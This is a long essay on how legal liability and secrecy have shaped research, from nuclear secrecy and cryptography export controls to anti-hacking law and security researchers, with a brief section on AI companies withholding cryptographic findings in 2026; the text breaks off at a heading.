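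Hundreds of people whose own jobs depended on clearance signed a public protest, so the case did not simply frighten physicists into silence. Ribe later led a research division there. Many physicists shunned Teller, who had testified against Oppenheimer, which was also a penalty. But signing a petition with a large majority of one's colleagues is safer than being the only person to advise the government against a weapon it favours. If the hearing had a chilling effect, it was most likely on private advice of this kind.

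Fear of association also spread beyond Los Alamos. The Illinois chapter of the Federation of American Scientists warned in June 1954 that physicists willing to work for the government might soon face a charge of having known Oppenheimer. Nobody appears to have measured whether recruitment fell. *Security Measures and Freedom of Thought* (Jahoda and Cook, 1952) examined how loyalty checks affected federal employees, but it predates the Oppenheimer hearing by two years. Jahoda's later account, *Morale in the Federal Civil Service*, explains that the research concentrated on people about whom investigators had found nothing damaging, and presents its findings as suggestive rather than exact.

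The closest measurement comes from Hollywood, where Tan and Wang (2024), in *McCarthyism, Media, and Political Repression*, found that actors and screenwriters accused of Communist ties suffered career setbacks, and that unaccused film-makers also avoided progressive subjects. This shows that accusing some people in a profession can change the work of others, though the result may not carry over to laboratories because studios had to please audiences and advertisers.

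### Stopping an outsider: the *Progressive* case

In the 1970s students began designing bombs from published sources to show how easily others could do it. They all agreed to censor themselves, but Howard Morland, a freelance writer, did not. He had taken only a few undergraduate science courses and had no security clearance. In 1978 *The Progressive*, a political monthly in Wisconsin, commissioned him to write about government secrecy. He spent six months reading, visiting weapons factories and museums, and interviewing officials, then wrote an account of how a hydrogen bomb works.

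According to *Born Secret* (DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues, 1981), four physicists who reviewed a draft of the article thought that any competent physicist could have worked out the ideas, that some of the details were wrong, and that building a weapon from them would still cost a large country billions of dollars. But one of them worried that the article would encourage research that might not otherwise begin. Another reader passed a copy to the Department of Energy, the commission's successor. The editors then sent the department their final version and asked it to check the facts.

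On 8 March 1979 the government asked a federal court to stop publication, and the court did so the next day. The magazine argued that its information was available to any diligent reader. The government replied, according to the opinion reproduced by Issues in Internet Law, that the article contained a core of previously unpublished material. Appeal judges were sceptical of the government's case, but they never ruled on it, because the government declared the case moot once similar information had appeared elsewhere. The article came out after about half a year, then the longest court-ordered delay of a publication in US history.

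The law therefore delayed an outsider but did not stop one. It also drew far more attention to a small magazine's article, which was the danger Bradbury had foreseen in 1946. No court decided whether privately created information can be born secret, so the uncertainty for researchers remained. The government last classified such information in 2001, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

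DeVolpi and his co-authors had more to lose than Morland, since the Department of Energy funded their employer, Argonne. They gave evidence in the case, criticised the department and wrote that they had felt "no hint of pressure" to stop. Their experience may not be typical, because people silenced by an employer would not have written the book.

### Fear of an enemy and fear of punishment

Physicists in 1940 feared a German bomb and withheld results that would have made them famous, so behaviour can change a great deal without personal liability. But that restraint depended on people agreeing about the danger. In 1939 Fermi and Joliot thought a bomb was a remote possibility, and one refusal in Paris was enough to end the attempt at secrecy. The scientists in Pennsylvania also disagreed with secrecy, yet they cut their chapter. State power could restrain people who did not share the government's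 fear, but it also restrained some who were repeating what was already public.

The comparison can't show how much of the later restraint came from the threat of prison. After 1946 the penalties arrived together with clearances, secure laboratories and federal jobs, and the Cold War gave many physicists a new enemy. Countries differed in more than their laws, so there is no clean control group like the one Galasso and colleagues used in chemistry.

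Secrecy also hides the outcome a study would need to measure. A paper missing from the open literature may exist as a classified report, or its author may never have written it. A researcher with access to both literatures could compare them but might not be allowed to publish the result. In a review of Wellerstein's book, the historian Shapin writes that the whole US government classified 52.8 million documents in 2015 because they reused existing secrets. Outsiders cannot tell how many of them contained science that would otherwise have appeared in a journal. Wellerstein wrote his history without a clearance so that he could publish freely, and he acknowledges, as quoted by the history website Bunk, that this leaves "many additional gaps in the story".

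## Contesting the rules: cryptography under export control

Physicists rarely challenged nuclear secrecy openly, but cryptographers, who design and break codes, spent more than twenty years contesting export rules that carried prison terms. Some gave talks despite a warning of prosecution, printed controlled code in a book or sued, while others stopped publishing. Some of those who stopped described this under oath for one of the lawsuits, so people who gave way are better documented in cryptography than in most fields.

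### Why encryption counted as a weapon

Until the 1970s almost no one but governments used strong encryption, so US law put it on the Munitions List with other military goods. Exporting a listed item without a licence broke the Arms Export Control Act of 1976. Diffie and Landau explain in *September 11th Did Not Change Cryptography Policy* that the State Department decided what to list. For cryptography it relied mainly on the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones.

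By the 1980s businesses also needed encryption, which made it look more like vehicles or copying machines, which the Commerce Department regulated much more lightly. But officials had no way to separate military codes from civilian ones, since a system that can protect a billion-dollar transfer can also protect a top-secret message.

Publishing could count as exporting because the rules covered technical data as well as machines. According to the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996), officials applied them even to open scientific meetings inside the United States, since foreigners might attend. In the 1990s officials extended this reasoning to the internet, where anyone abroad could download a file. The rules were looser for paper, and in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999) the Ninth Circuit described how an author could export a printed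 program freely but needed a licence to send the same text on a floppy disk.

### The Meyer letter

In July 1977 J. A. Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which was about to hold a symposium at Cornell University. Meyer warned that the institute and its authors might face prosecution for publishing articles on encryption. He gave only his home address, but reporters from *Science* discovered that he worked for the NSA. A Senate committee later found that he had acted on his own initiative, according to Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*. (This is a different author from the nuclear historian Wellerstein.)

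Meyer listed the journal issues that contained articles by Martin Hellman of Stanford University, but did not name him. In 1976 Hellman and Whitfield Diffie had published the idea behind public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. Hellman recalled that the possible penalty was about five years in jail, according to SciLogs' *The Professor vs. the NSA*.

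Hellman took the letter to John Schwartz, Stanford's lawyer. Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) recounts that Schwartz thought publication was legal and that a prosecution might fail under the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Schwartz promised that the university would defend Hellman in court, but said that if a court found him guilty, "we can't pay your fine and we can't go to jail for you".

Two of Hellman's students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, had planned to present their own papers. Schwartz advised against it because they were not Stanford employees, so the university might struggle to justify paying their legal bills, and because a long case would do more damage to a new PhD than to a tenured professor. The students wanted to speak anyway at first. After talking to their families, they agreed to stand on the stage while Hellman presented the work, and the government took no action.

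The threat therefore shifted the risk from the students to Hellman without changing what the audience heard. He could protect them because he had tenure and his university's support, though neither could have kept him out of prison.

### Secrecy orders and voluntary review

In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a professor of electrical engineering. Six months later the Patent Office, acting under a 1951 law, ordered him to keep it secret or face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. Officials gave no reason, end date or route of appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler. Protests over both cases attracted wide press coverage, and the government lifted Davida's order in June 1978 and the engineers' in October.

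The NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, first sought a law like the Atomic Energy Act to control cryptographic research. An internal NSA history, quoted by Corrigan-Gibbs, describes the proposal as "dead on arrival". Congress wanted fewer Pentagon restrictions on trade, and the Carter administration was wary of interfering with academic freedom.

The agency could still influence researchers through their grants. In 1980 Inman told the National Science Foundation (NSF) that publishing the results of projects Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest had proposed could damage national security. The NSA offered to consider funding the projects itself. Adleman feared that his work would become classified, so he insisted on an NSF grant and got one in December. The grant required him to submit any results that might be classifiable and wait up to 60 days before publishing them. Rivest's employer, the Massachusetts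 Institute of Technology (MIT), objected to that condition and negotiated different wording. Rivest received his grant nine months after Adleman.

A study group of mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel also looked for a compromise. It rejected compulsory review and proposed that authors voluntarily send papers to the NSA when they submitted them to journals. Authors could ignore the agency's advice. Davida, the only member to dissent, argued that a voluntary system could lead to a compulsory one.

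Wallerstein reports that about 46 papers had gone through the review by 1982. The NSA had concerns about two, which it resolved with the authors. The field had only a few dozen researchers and published fewer than 100 papers a year, so even if the review had been running for two years, it covered roughly a quarter of the field's papers or more. Many cryptographers evidently preferred an optional check to a fight, perhaps because it was little trouble and they could refuse any changes. MIT was already sending the agency all its cryptography papers.

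The National Research Council wrote in 1996 that the NSA had requested only a few changes under voluntary review and that there appeared to be "no long-term chilling effects on academic research". That conclusion does not cover export control as a whole, and it relies on an earlier report rather than a survey.

### PGP and the printed book

Phil Zimmermann wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that gave ordinary computer users strong encryption. It spread abroad over the internet, and in 1993 federal investigators began examining whether he had illegally exported it. They closed the case in 1996 without charging him.

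During the investigation MIT Press published the program's source code, the text that programmers write and read, as a book. In *Declaration of Robert V. Prior*, the book's editor describes sending the proofs to the State Department in January 1995 with a letter arguing that the book needed no licence. More than four months later he had received no official answer. On 6 June the press shipped the book to its British warehouse and to customers in Europe, Israel, Australia and Japan. That day a State Department official told Prior informally that the NSA wanted to control the book. The government took no action, and the book sold out two printings.

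James Demberger, a hobbyist without a publisher, got a different response when he posted a small encryption program to an internet discussion group in September 1994. Within two weeks the State Department told him he had exported a defence article without a licence. After several more letters, it warned that further violations could lead to "criminal and civil action".

### The lawsuits

As a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. In 1992 he asked the State Department whether he could publish it and learned that he needed a licence. The following year he submitted the program, its companion program, a mathematical description and two sets of instructions separately, to see which of them officials would restrict. They classed all five as defence articles. In a 1993 telephone call, an official told him that someone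 who put controlled information in a public library could face penalties if it reached a foreigner.

Bernstein sued in February 1995. Four months later the government wrote that it did not control the mathematical description after all. A district judge ruled in his favour in December 1996, and again in August 1997 after the government moved the rules to the Commerce Department. In May 1999 two of three Ninth Circuit judges agreed that source code was a form of scientific expression and that the licensing system was unconstitutional because it gave officials unlimited discretion.

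The court withdrew that opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case. Before the rehearing took place, the government relaxed the rules, and the judges sent the case back to the lower court. As Diffie and Landau note, this also spared the government a Supreme Court ruling that could have struck down the controls.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, filed a similar suit over material for a course on computers and the law. He lost in the district court, but the Sixth Circuit reversed. In LinuxSecurity's *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed*, Junger wrote that his case had become the leading one holding that the First Amendment protects computer programs. The engineer Phil Karn sued over the distinction between code on paper and code on disk, and agreed to drop the suit after the government changed the rules in 2000. In *The Applied Cryptography Case*, he says that "for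 all practical purposes I got everything I wanted".

### Abandoned work and weaker products

Even Bernstein held work back. In a 1996 statement to the court, *Declaration of Daniel J. Bernstein*, he said that he had kept other papers and programs unpublished and turned down an offer to print Snuffle in a well-known textbook. In 2002 he told the court that he had "severely limited" his time on cryptography before 1999, and that fear of the rules still led him to limit that work, though less than before.

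*Declaration of Michael Paul Johnson*, a statement collected by lawyers contesting the export rules, describes how Johnson released an encryption program based on his master's thesis. After the NSA told him that exporting it was restricted, he stopped publishing on cryptography because he feared for his finances, his freedom and his job, which required a security clearance. This is unusually direct evidence of personal fear, although it does not separate his fear of prison from his fear of losing his job.

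*Declaration of Lawrence Miller* describes Miller's student project at George Washington University, which managed encryption keys. About 70% of his class was foreign, so he worried that showing classmates the project might be a crime. The State Department replied that he needed no licence as long as no controlled cryptographic software left the country, but did not say whether his project contained any. The university's legal office was not interested. Miller took an incomplete grade, and the following semester his professor had two US citizens review the project, one of whom had never taken the course.

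In *Declaration of Matt Blaze*, Blaze says his employer, AT&T, decided how he could distribute a program he had written to protect computer files. The company's lawyers told him he could not legally put it on the internet, so he had to answer each request individually and check that the person was a US citizen in the United States. He and a Greek researcher at Columbia University also gave up the experimental part of a joint project because they could not legally exchange code.

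Bernstein's lawyers chose these witnesses to support his case, so their testimony can't show how common such experiences were. Diffie and Landau write that most researchers had ignored the law, but they give no count. The Ninth Circuit saw "ample evidence" of self-censorship in the field, but the example it quoted was of companies reluctant to criticise the licensing process, not of scientists abandoning research.

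There is better evidence that the rules weakened products. Each extra bit in an encryption key doubles the number of keys an attacker must try. Diffie and Landau estimate that a 1992 personal computer could crack a message encrypted with a 40-bit key in about a month. The table extends their estimate to other key lengths.

| Key length | Example | Time to crack on the same computer |
|---|---|---|
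| 32 bits | Johnson's commercial program, after changes the NSA demanded | About 3 hours |
| 40 bits | Products that qualified for quicker export approval from 1992 | About a month |
| 56 bits | The US government's standard for sensitive unclassified data | About 5,500 years |
| 64 bits | Limit for uncontrolled mass-market products in a 1998 international agreement | About 1.4 million years |

Johnson spent more than a year getting permission to export a program that took about two weeks to write. The NSA also made him keep the source code secret, which made serious cryptographers less likely to trust it. Meanwhile, programmers abroad released stronger competing products. Lotus, a software company owned by IBM, sold a product with 56-bit keys but gave the US government 16 of those bits, according to Tech Monitor. That left the government only 40 bits to find.

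Americans also got weaker products, although no law restricted encryption at home. The typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, and selling separate strong and weak versions was expensive. These companies were mainly protecting their sales, so the weaker products are evidence of the rules' commercial effects rather than of fear of personal liability.

### Why the government gave way

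In 1996 a National Research Council panel, most of whose members had security clearances, concluded that wider use of cryptography would do more good than harm and recommended looser export controls. Late that year President Clinton moved control of civilian encryption exports to the Commerce Department, which relaxed the rules for products that allowed someone other than the user to recover the key. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* describes further relaxation in 1998, including for 56-bit products.

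By 1999 a bill to loosen controls had passed five committees of the House of Representatives. In September Vice President Gore, who needed Silicon Valley's support for his presidential campaign, announced that the government would give in. From 14 January 2000, companies could export retail products with keys of any length. Controls remained on some sales to foreign governments. In 2002 officials announced a $95,000 fine for unlicensed exports in 1998 and 1999.

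Diffie and Landau attribute the change mainly to the internet, which had made encryption essential to commerce. Programmers around the world were also sharing source code, so foreigners could add strong encryption to American software themselves. The US military wanted cheap commercial products that were secure enough to use. The lawsuits added pressure, but they probably would not have brought about such a large change without the computer industry.

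The industry also supported researchers directly. RSA Data Security, which sold encryption software, backed Bernstein in the Ninth Circuit, as did a scientific association and a free-speech group. Lawyers represented him for free. Stanford supported Hellman, and MIT supported Zimmermann's book. The students and hobbyists who backed down usually had no such support.

Legal uncertainty affected these groups differently. Hellman felt confident enough to go ahead because Stanford's lawyer thought the law was probably on his side. Miller faced an unclear rule without a lawyer and stopped. Calfee and Craswell predict excess caution when a rule is vague and enforcement seems likely, and an official letter probably led a student to greatly overestimate the chance of enforcement.

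Cryptographers could also appeal to the public in a way that plague researchers and bomb designers could not. Hellman could argue that publishing strong codes would protect businesses and private citizens, and newspapers could report the dispute as a matter of free speech.

### The findings of December 2026

AI companies have since had to decide whether to publish ways of breaking codes. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and another on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use, and the company published both.

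On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that researchers testing unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US government's new post-quantum standards. They had promptly told the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. The companies restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods, the exact discovery dates and the names of the affected codes. They planned to move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027.

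The companies cite no law, licence or government order that required them to report the weaknesses or withhold the methods. The export rules had also become much less restrictive of publication since Bernstein's lawsuit. The public evidence suggests that the companies' restraint was voluntary, like that of the American physicists who sent their fission papers to Breit's committee in 1940. But the companies had reasons besides public safety. Derek Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat to the public’* that they were also resisting calls to restrict cryptographic research by US AI companies. Cooperating with officials may have helped them resist those calls.

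The government's interests had also changed since 1977, when the NSA feared that Hellman's work would make foreign messages harder to read. In December 2026 the agency was urging Americans to replace vulnerable codes quickly. The companies agreed, so they had much less reason than Hellman to defy it. It is not public whether officials mentioned any legal power during the consultations, or whether any individual researcher feared a penalty.

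## Dropping or hiding findings: computer security research under anti-hacking law

After 2000, American cryptographers could publish their own codes with little to fear from the government. People who look for flaws in other people's software and devices faced more legal risk, because a company can sue them for testing its product as well as ask the police to act. Most of the evidence on how they respond to that risk comes from two surveys and two sets of interviews.

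### The laws that cover testing

The main US anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), makes people liable for obtaining information by accessing a computer "without authorization" or by going beyond the access they have. Prosecutors can bring charges, and anyone who suffers at least $5,000 of harm can sue. Park and Albert explain that testing one's own device is generally safe. The Supreme Court ruled in *Van Buren* (2021) that people who misuse access they legitimately hold generally do not break this law. But courts have found people liable for reaching a server that its owner had mistakenly set up to answer anyone. Some courts have also counted a company's letter telling someone to stop as evidence that later access was unauthorised.

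Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) bans bypassing digital locks on copyrighted works. Congress meant it to protect music and film, but software is copyrighted too, so the ban covers many of the protections security testers have to get past. Most courts apply it even if the tester has a legal right to copy what is behind the lock. Copyright holders can sue, and prosecutors can bring charges if someone bypassed the lock deliberately and for profit.

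In the UK, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorised access to computer programs a crime and has no defence for researchers. In both countries, contracts such as licence agreements, website terms and non-disclosure agreements also often forbid reverse engineering (taking a product apart to learn how it works). Breaking such a term is not a crime and the damages are usually small, so companies more often close the researcher's account than sue.

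Several of these laws can apply to one test. Park and Albert give the example of a researcher who tests the alarm system in a friend's house. Under the CFAA, the researcher needs the friend's permission, but that permission does not cover the alarm company's equipment. Reprogramming a window sensor so that it always reports the window as closed could count as bypassing a lock under the DMCA. The friend's subscription contract may forbid any testing at all.

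### The Princeton paper and later threats

Gamero-Garrido and colleagues say the most famous legal threat under the DMCA was made against Princeton University researchers. In September 2000 the Secure Digital Music Initiative, a group of music and technology companies, challenged the public to remove the digital watermarks it planned to use against copying. A team led by Edward Felten found ways to do so and wrote a paper about them. In April 2001, shortly before the team was to present it at a conference, a recording-industry lawyer warned Felten that publishing it could lead to action under the DMCA. The team withdrew the paper.

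In June the team sued for the right to publish, with help from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. The industry said it had not intended to sue, and the team presented the paper at another conference in August. A judge dismissed the case in November, so no court decided whether a scientific paper can break the ban on circumvention. The threat delayed the paper by about four months, but the researchers had jobs at well-known institutions and free lawyers, and a student working alone might have dropped it.

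Disclose.io, a project that promotes legal protection for researchers, keeps an archive called *Research Threats*, which listed 75 confirmed threats against them by July 2026. Four computer science students in Malta told a company about flaws in its timetabling app, gave it 90 days to fix them and asked about a reward. Police raided the homes of three of the students and strip-searched all three. In 2024 the city of Columbus, Ohio, sued Connor Goodwolf, who had told a television station how much personal data hackers had stolen from the city.

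The archive must miss most threats, since it has no entry between July 2024 and May 2026. About 59 of the 112 respondents to *Under Pressure*, the early-2026 survey by the journalists Dissent Doe and Zack Whittaker, said that they or their employer had received a legal threat at some point.

### Asking for permission

Researchers can remove much of the legal risk by getting the company's permission first. When officials considered a wider DMCA exemption for security research in 2014, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, argued that almost all software companies already had procedures for working with outside researchers. Gamero-Garrido and colleagues checked this claim by asking 75 companies.

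They picked makers of consumer electronics and software, with combined revenue of more than $1.5 trillion, and chose one product from each. Two professors and two independent researchers, all with established reputations, emailed the companies to ask whether they could test the product and possibly bypass its protections. About half the emails mentioned the DMCA, but this made no statistically significant difference to the answers. If a company did not reply, three of the four researchers sent its lawyers a registered letter.

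The team counted only companies that had clearly received the request, and left out six exchanges that it had ended itself, mostly because the company insisted on a phone call. Of the remaining 53 companies, 18 had a public policy on reporting flaws and 15 said yes to the request.

| Who asked | Companies that said yes | Companies counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professors | 13 | 33 | 39% |
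| Independent researchers | 2 | 20 | 10% |

A gap this large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.028), but it depends on very few researchers. The American independent sent no letters and got only three replies, so at least 17 of the 20 companies in the second row heard from the same person, who lived in the European Union. Some of those companies may have ignored the request because it came from abroad. Still, the gap is about as wide among all the companies contacted (13 of 38 for the professors and 2 of 37 for the independents).

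Only two of the 15 companies that said yes set no conditions. Twelve asked for advance warning of any findings, four wanted control over what the researchers published, and two required a non-disclosure agreement. According to Schneier on Security's *Legal Restrictions on Vulnerability Disclosure* (2025), Kendra Albert, who co-wrote the legal guide with Park, argues that such agreements silence researchers while letting companies leave flaws unfixed. Researchers who sign one may keep a finding secret because they promised to, even if the legal risk alone would not have stopped them from publishing it.

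Three researchers who had agreed to send the requests pulled out of the study. Two of them feared retaliation from companies, because they often dealt with manufacturers and some of their projects depended on company money. They were protecting their funding and contacts, so a safe harbour from lawsuits would not have reassured them.

### How often fear changed a project

The same team's survey of 110 security researchers gives the best available estimate of how often legal fear changes their work. Of the respondents, 49% had feared legal action over their research. Of those, 53% (about 29 people, or roughly a quarter of the sample) said the fear had made them change or drop a project. Twenty-two percent had been threatened with legal action, and two people had been defendants in court.

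The control questions asked about four other reasons for passing over a target, and the answers suggest that respondents were not simply agreeing with every reason. Of the respondents, 14% strongly agreed with legal concern but with none of the other reasons. But only 38% agreed to any degree that legal concerns had made them pass over a target, so the law did not decide most respondents' choices.

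Few of the people invited answered the survey, so the percentages could be far off. If none of the people who didn't answer had ever changed a project out of fear, the true share would be about 2% instead of a quarter. The survey shows that the effect exists, but its size is uncertain.

Threats affected people in opposite ways. Of the 24 respondents who had received one, 12 strongly agreed that legal concerns had made them avoid a target and 7 strongly disagreed. In written answers, more than 15 people said they had stopped working on risky targets, and one had destroyed their notes. Others released their findings anonymously, in one case through a journalist. One respondent wrote that a threat was meant to silence them, so they "obviously did the exact opposite".

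### Flaws kept secret

One of Gamero-Garrido's respondents wrote, "I sat on a vuln for a decade". Pisaniello and colleagues call this stockpiling, and researchers they interviewed had also kept security flaws to themselves for fear of legal consequences. Park and Thomas interviewed 36 people for the same study. Some had abandoned projects, and one said of a talk, "I just bowed and pulled the talk, simple as that".

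Stockpiles of undisclosed flaws also attract buyers. *Above the Parapets*, disclose.io's article on the interviews, reports that three researchers had been offered large sums for the flaws they had found and for their silence, sometimes by people they could not identify. One said they had refused, but had thought about moving their whole family to a better neighbourhood. A law against hacking can therefore leave dangerous information with someone who has a reason to sell it.

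A flaw that nobody reports can stay open for a long time. Gamero-Garrido and colleagues cite a study by the research organisation RAND that found previously unknown flaws lasted 6.9 years on average. AI may shorten that time, because it finds flaws much faster. *Above the Parapets* reports that Anthropic had found 1,596 flaws in 281 open-source projects, and that only 97 of the flaws had been fixed. An attacker with similar tools could rediscover an unreported flaw before its finder feels safe enough to report it.

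Interviewees cited contract law as a source of risk far more often than any other, followed by the CFAA, the DMCA, defamation, the Computer Misuse Act and fraud. This ranking probably reflects how often each problem comes up rather than how much people fear it. Some online services are hard to test without breaking their terms, a problem that also affects outside tests of AI models. Breaking those terms rarely has serious consequences. Hacking charges are much rarer but much more serious, and more than one interviewee had gone to prison before a court overturned the conviction.

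People also take contract terms less seriously than criminal law. In an earlier study, described in Help Net Security's *How security researchers deal with risks stemming from their activities*, the non-profit Center for Democracy & Technology interviewed 20 researchers about how they choose projects. According to Gizmodo, some thought terms of service were unenforceable and carried on regardless. The Center also found that nearly every documented case of companies or officials mistreating researchers involved disclosure, when researchers tell the company or the public what they found.

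### Why many threatened researchers still publish

The results of *Under Pressure* and the interviews are closer than they first appear. In *Under Pressure*, 63% of the 59 people who had received a legal threat did not withdraw or change their work, but about 22 did.

| Survey | What respondents reported | Who was asked | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamero-Garrido and colleagues | Fear of legal action changed or ended a project | All 110 | About 26% |
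| Gamero-Garrido and colleagues | Legal concerns made them pass over a target | All 110 | 38% |
| *Under Pressure* | They changed or withdrew work after a legal threat | About 59 who had received one | 37% |
| *Under Pressure* | Fear of threats affected their work | All 112 | 44% |

The last row includes fear of criminals, who had threatened about a third of the respondents. One organisation, for example, had avoided mentioning a particular gang for a time. A fifth of the respondents were journalists, so the 44% does not measure how many researchers fear the law.

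Timing explains much of the remaining difference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a test would bring a researcher a reward of 10, take effort they count as a loss of 6, and carry an expected legal loss of 5. The total is −1, so a researcher who considers the legal risk at the start won't begin. Someone who has already done the work compares only the reward of 10 with the legal loss of 5, and publishes. Publishing is still worthwhile even if a lawyer's letter raises the expected loss to 8. The same fear can therefore prevent many projects from starting but stop few finished ones from being published.

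The law reinforces this pattern. The CFAA punishes access, so publishing finished work after a threat does not violate it again, but continuing to test the company's servers might.

Legal and institutional support also affects whether researchers withdraw their work. More than half of the respondents to *Under Pressure* were security researchers with an employer, and 73% of those who had received legal threats consulted a lawyer. Some researchers withdrew their work because they had no lawyer or employer to defend them. One lawyer told Park and Thomas that companies often gave up as soon as a lawyer appeared for the researcher. In other cases the employer decided to withdraw the work to avoid a lawsuit, so a withdrawal after a threat can reflect an institution's caution rather than the researcher's fear.

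How each study recruited its participants matters less than it might seem. *Under Pressure* advertised for people in the field and asked about threats, so people who had been threatened were more likely to answer. Park and Thomas looked for people who had experienced legal risk, but Park's call for volunteers, *Research on legal risk experiences*, also invited people with good experiences and those who had only had to think seriously about the risk. Park and Thomas interviewed researchers who persevered as well as those who gave up. Neither study can estimate how many people never entered the field.

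### Whether reforms reduced the fear

In 2022 the US Justice Department advised federal prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges against people who had only done good-faith security research designed to avoid harm. The department took its definition of good faith from the DMCA exemption, which officials renew every three years. The exemption covers devices that the researcher acquired lawfully and systems whose owner has agreed to the testing. Researchers must design their work to avoid harm and use what they learn mainly to improve security, but they do not need to ask the manufacturer first.

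Officials widened the exemption considerably in 2018 and slightly in 2021. Xiao, Sellars and colleagues wrote in *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) that the risks under the CFAA, the DMCA and terms of service were better understood and "in some respects considerably improved".

Both reforms leave gaps. The Justice Department's policy does not bind courts, state prosecutors or companies that want to sue. The DMCA exemption does not protect against CFAA claims or cover people who distribute tools for bypassing locks. Apple accused Corellium, whose software imitates an iPhone so that researchers can test it, of distributing such tools, but the parties settled before a court decided those claims. Neither reform removes contract terms, the risk that interviewees named most often.

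Nobody appears to have measured researchers' fear before and after either reform. Nor can the two surveys show whether threats rose. In the 2017 study, 22% of respondents had received a threat, compared with 52% of the researchers in *Under Pressure*, but the later survey also counted threats to employers and was advertised as a survey about threats.

Researchers interviewed between November 2024 and January 2026, after the 2022 policy, still described legal risk as serious and common. Some acknowledged that certain risks had fallen but doubted the improvement would last, because it often depended on informal decisions or guidance that officials could change. Bernstein likewise kept limiting his work in cryptography after the government relaxed the export rules.

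Researchers may also have had little fear of prosecution before the policy. Federal prosecutors bring few CFAA cases, so researchers who knew this would have worried more about lawsuits from companies. The DMCA exemption should matter more to these researchers because it protects them from private lawsuits. A study could test this by comparing reports of flaws in devices that researchers can buy, which the exemption covers, with reports of flaws in online services, which it usually does not. If the exemption reduced fear, reports on devices should have risen faster than reports on online services after 2018.

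Companies can also promise not to sue. Park and Albert warn that a programme that rewards people for reporting flaws does not prevent a lawsuit unless the company makes that promise, and the company can withdraw it. In 2020 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found flaws in Voatz, a voting app used in several US elections. According to Lawfare, the company denied the findings and removed its legal protections for independent researchers. HackerOne, a platform that connects researchers with companies, then dropped Voatz.

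A researcher known as Nightmare Eclipse published unpatched Windows flaws along with code to exploit them. Microsoft responded in May 2026 with a statement that mentioned its Digital Crimes Unit and cooperation with law enforcement, which many in the field took as a threat. It later said it did not intend to take legal action over legitimate research alone. Publishing working attack code before a fix exists can endanger users, so a company can reasonably want to discourage it, but other researchers can't easily tell from such a statement where Microsoft draws the line.

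### The proposed British defence

British researchers are still waiting for a comparable reform. In 2020, CyberUp, a campaign to change the Computer Misuse Act, found that 80% of security professionals worried about prosecution for doing their jobs, according to a Computer Weekly timeline. Campaigners have an interest in a high figure, and the finding doesn't show how many people abandoned work because of that worry. In a parliamentary committee in February 2026, the opposition proposed a mandatory review of whether researchers need a legal defence (TheyWorkForYou, *New Clause 18*, 2026).

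The government had already promised a defence in December 2025. Five months later, the news site The Record reported in *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* that, according to people briefed on the plans, the defence would cover only scanning of internet-connected systems, and only by British nationals with a particular accreditation. About 300 people held that accreditation, some 0.4% of the industry's workforce. They would have to do the work themselves and stop as soon as they found a flaw, before confirming that it was real. The plans did not address testing by AI agents.

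A defence that narrow would do little for the independent researchers and students who appear most likely to back down. The government reportedly fears that a broad defence would give criminals legal cover. People in the industry reply that Germany, France, the Netherlands, Belgium and the United States have less restrictive laws and have reported no difficulty prosecuting cybercriminals.

A programmer in Germany found a flaw in a company's software while working for a customer, and published it after the company had taken the service offline. Police seized the programmer's computers in September 2021. The programmer said the password was readable in plain text in one of the program's files, but in January 2024 a court fined the programmer €3,000 for unauthorised access and spying on data.

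In practice, British researchers rely on prosecutors choosing not to charge them. One told The Record that they had entered a criminal's network during an investigation and admitted this to a senior police officer, who told them not to worry because prosecutors would consider the public interest. Researchers and industry groups said that nobody could use such an assurance to buy professional insurance or instruct colleagues, and some British firms already send sensitive work through countries with clearer laws.

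## Avoiding colleagues and grants: export prosecutions and the China Initiative

Scientists who work with foreign colleagues can get into legal trouble over whom they teach, whom they publish with and what they write on a grant form. In the United States that risk rose sharply in 2018, when federal agencies began investigating academics with ties to China. Economists have since compared the publications of more than 100,000 scientists, so lost collaboration is much better documented in this case than in plague research or nuclear physics.

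### When teaching counts as exporting

The export rules that cryptographers contested can also apply to teaching. A professor who explains a controlled technology to a foreign student in Ohio may need a licence, just as if they had sent the information abroad. Lawyers call this a deemed export. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's guide *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026), whether a licence is needed depends on the technology, the person's nationality and institution, and what the person will do with the information. Training someone or giving them access to a laboratory can be enough to require one.

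Most academic science escapes this rule because fundamental research is exempt. The regulations define fundamental research as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results people ordinarily publish and share widely, and for which the researchers have not accepted restrictions for commercial or national security reasons. The principle goes back to a 1985 directive in which the Reagan administration said the government should classify federally funded university research that needed protection and keep the rest as open as possible.

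The exemption therefore depends on the terms of the work, not on how dangerous it is. If two laboratories ran the same experiment with the same foreign student, only the one whose contract limits publication might need a licence. A professor who signs such a contract without reading it closely could break the law without changing how the laboratory works.

### The Roth case

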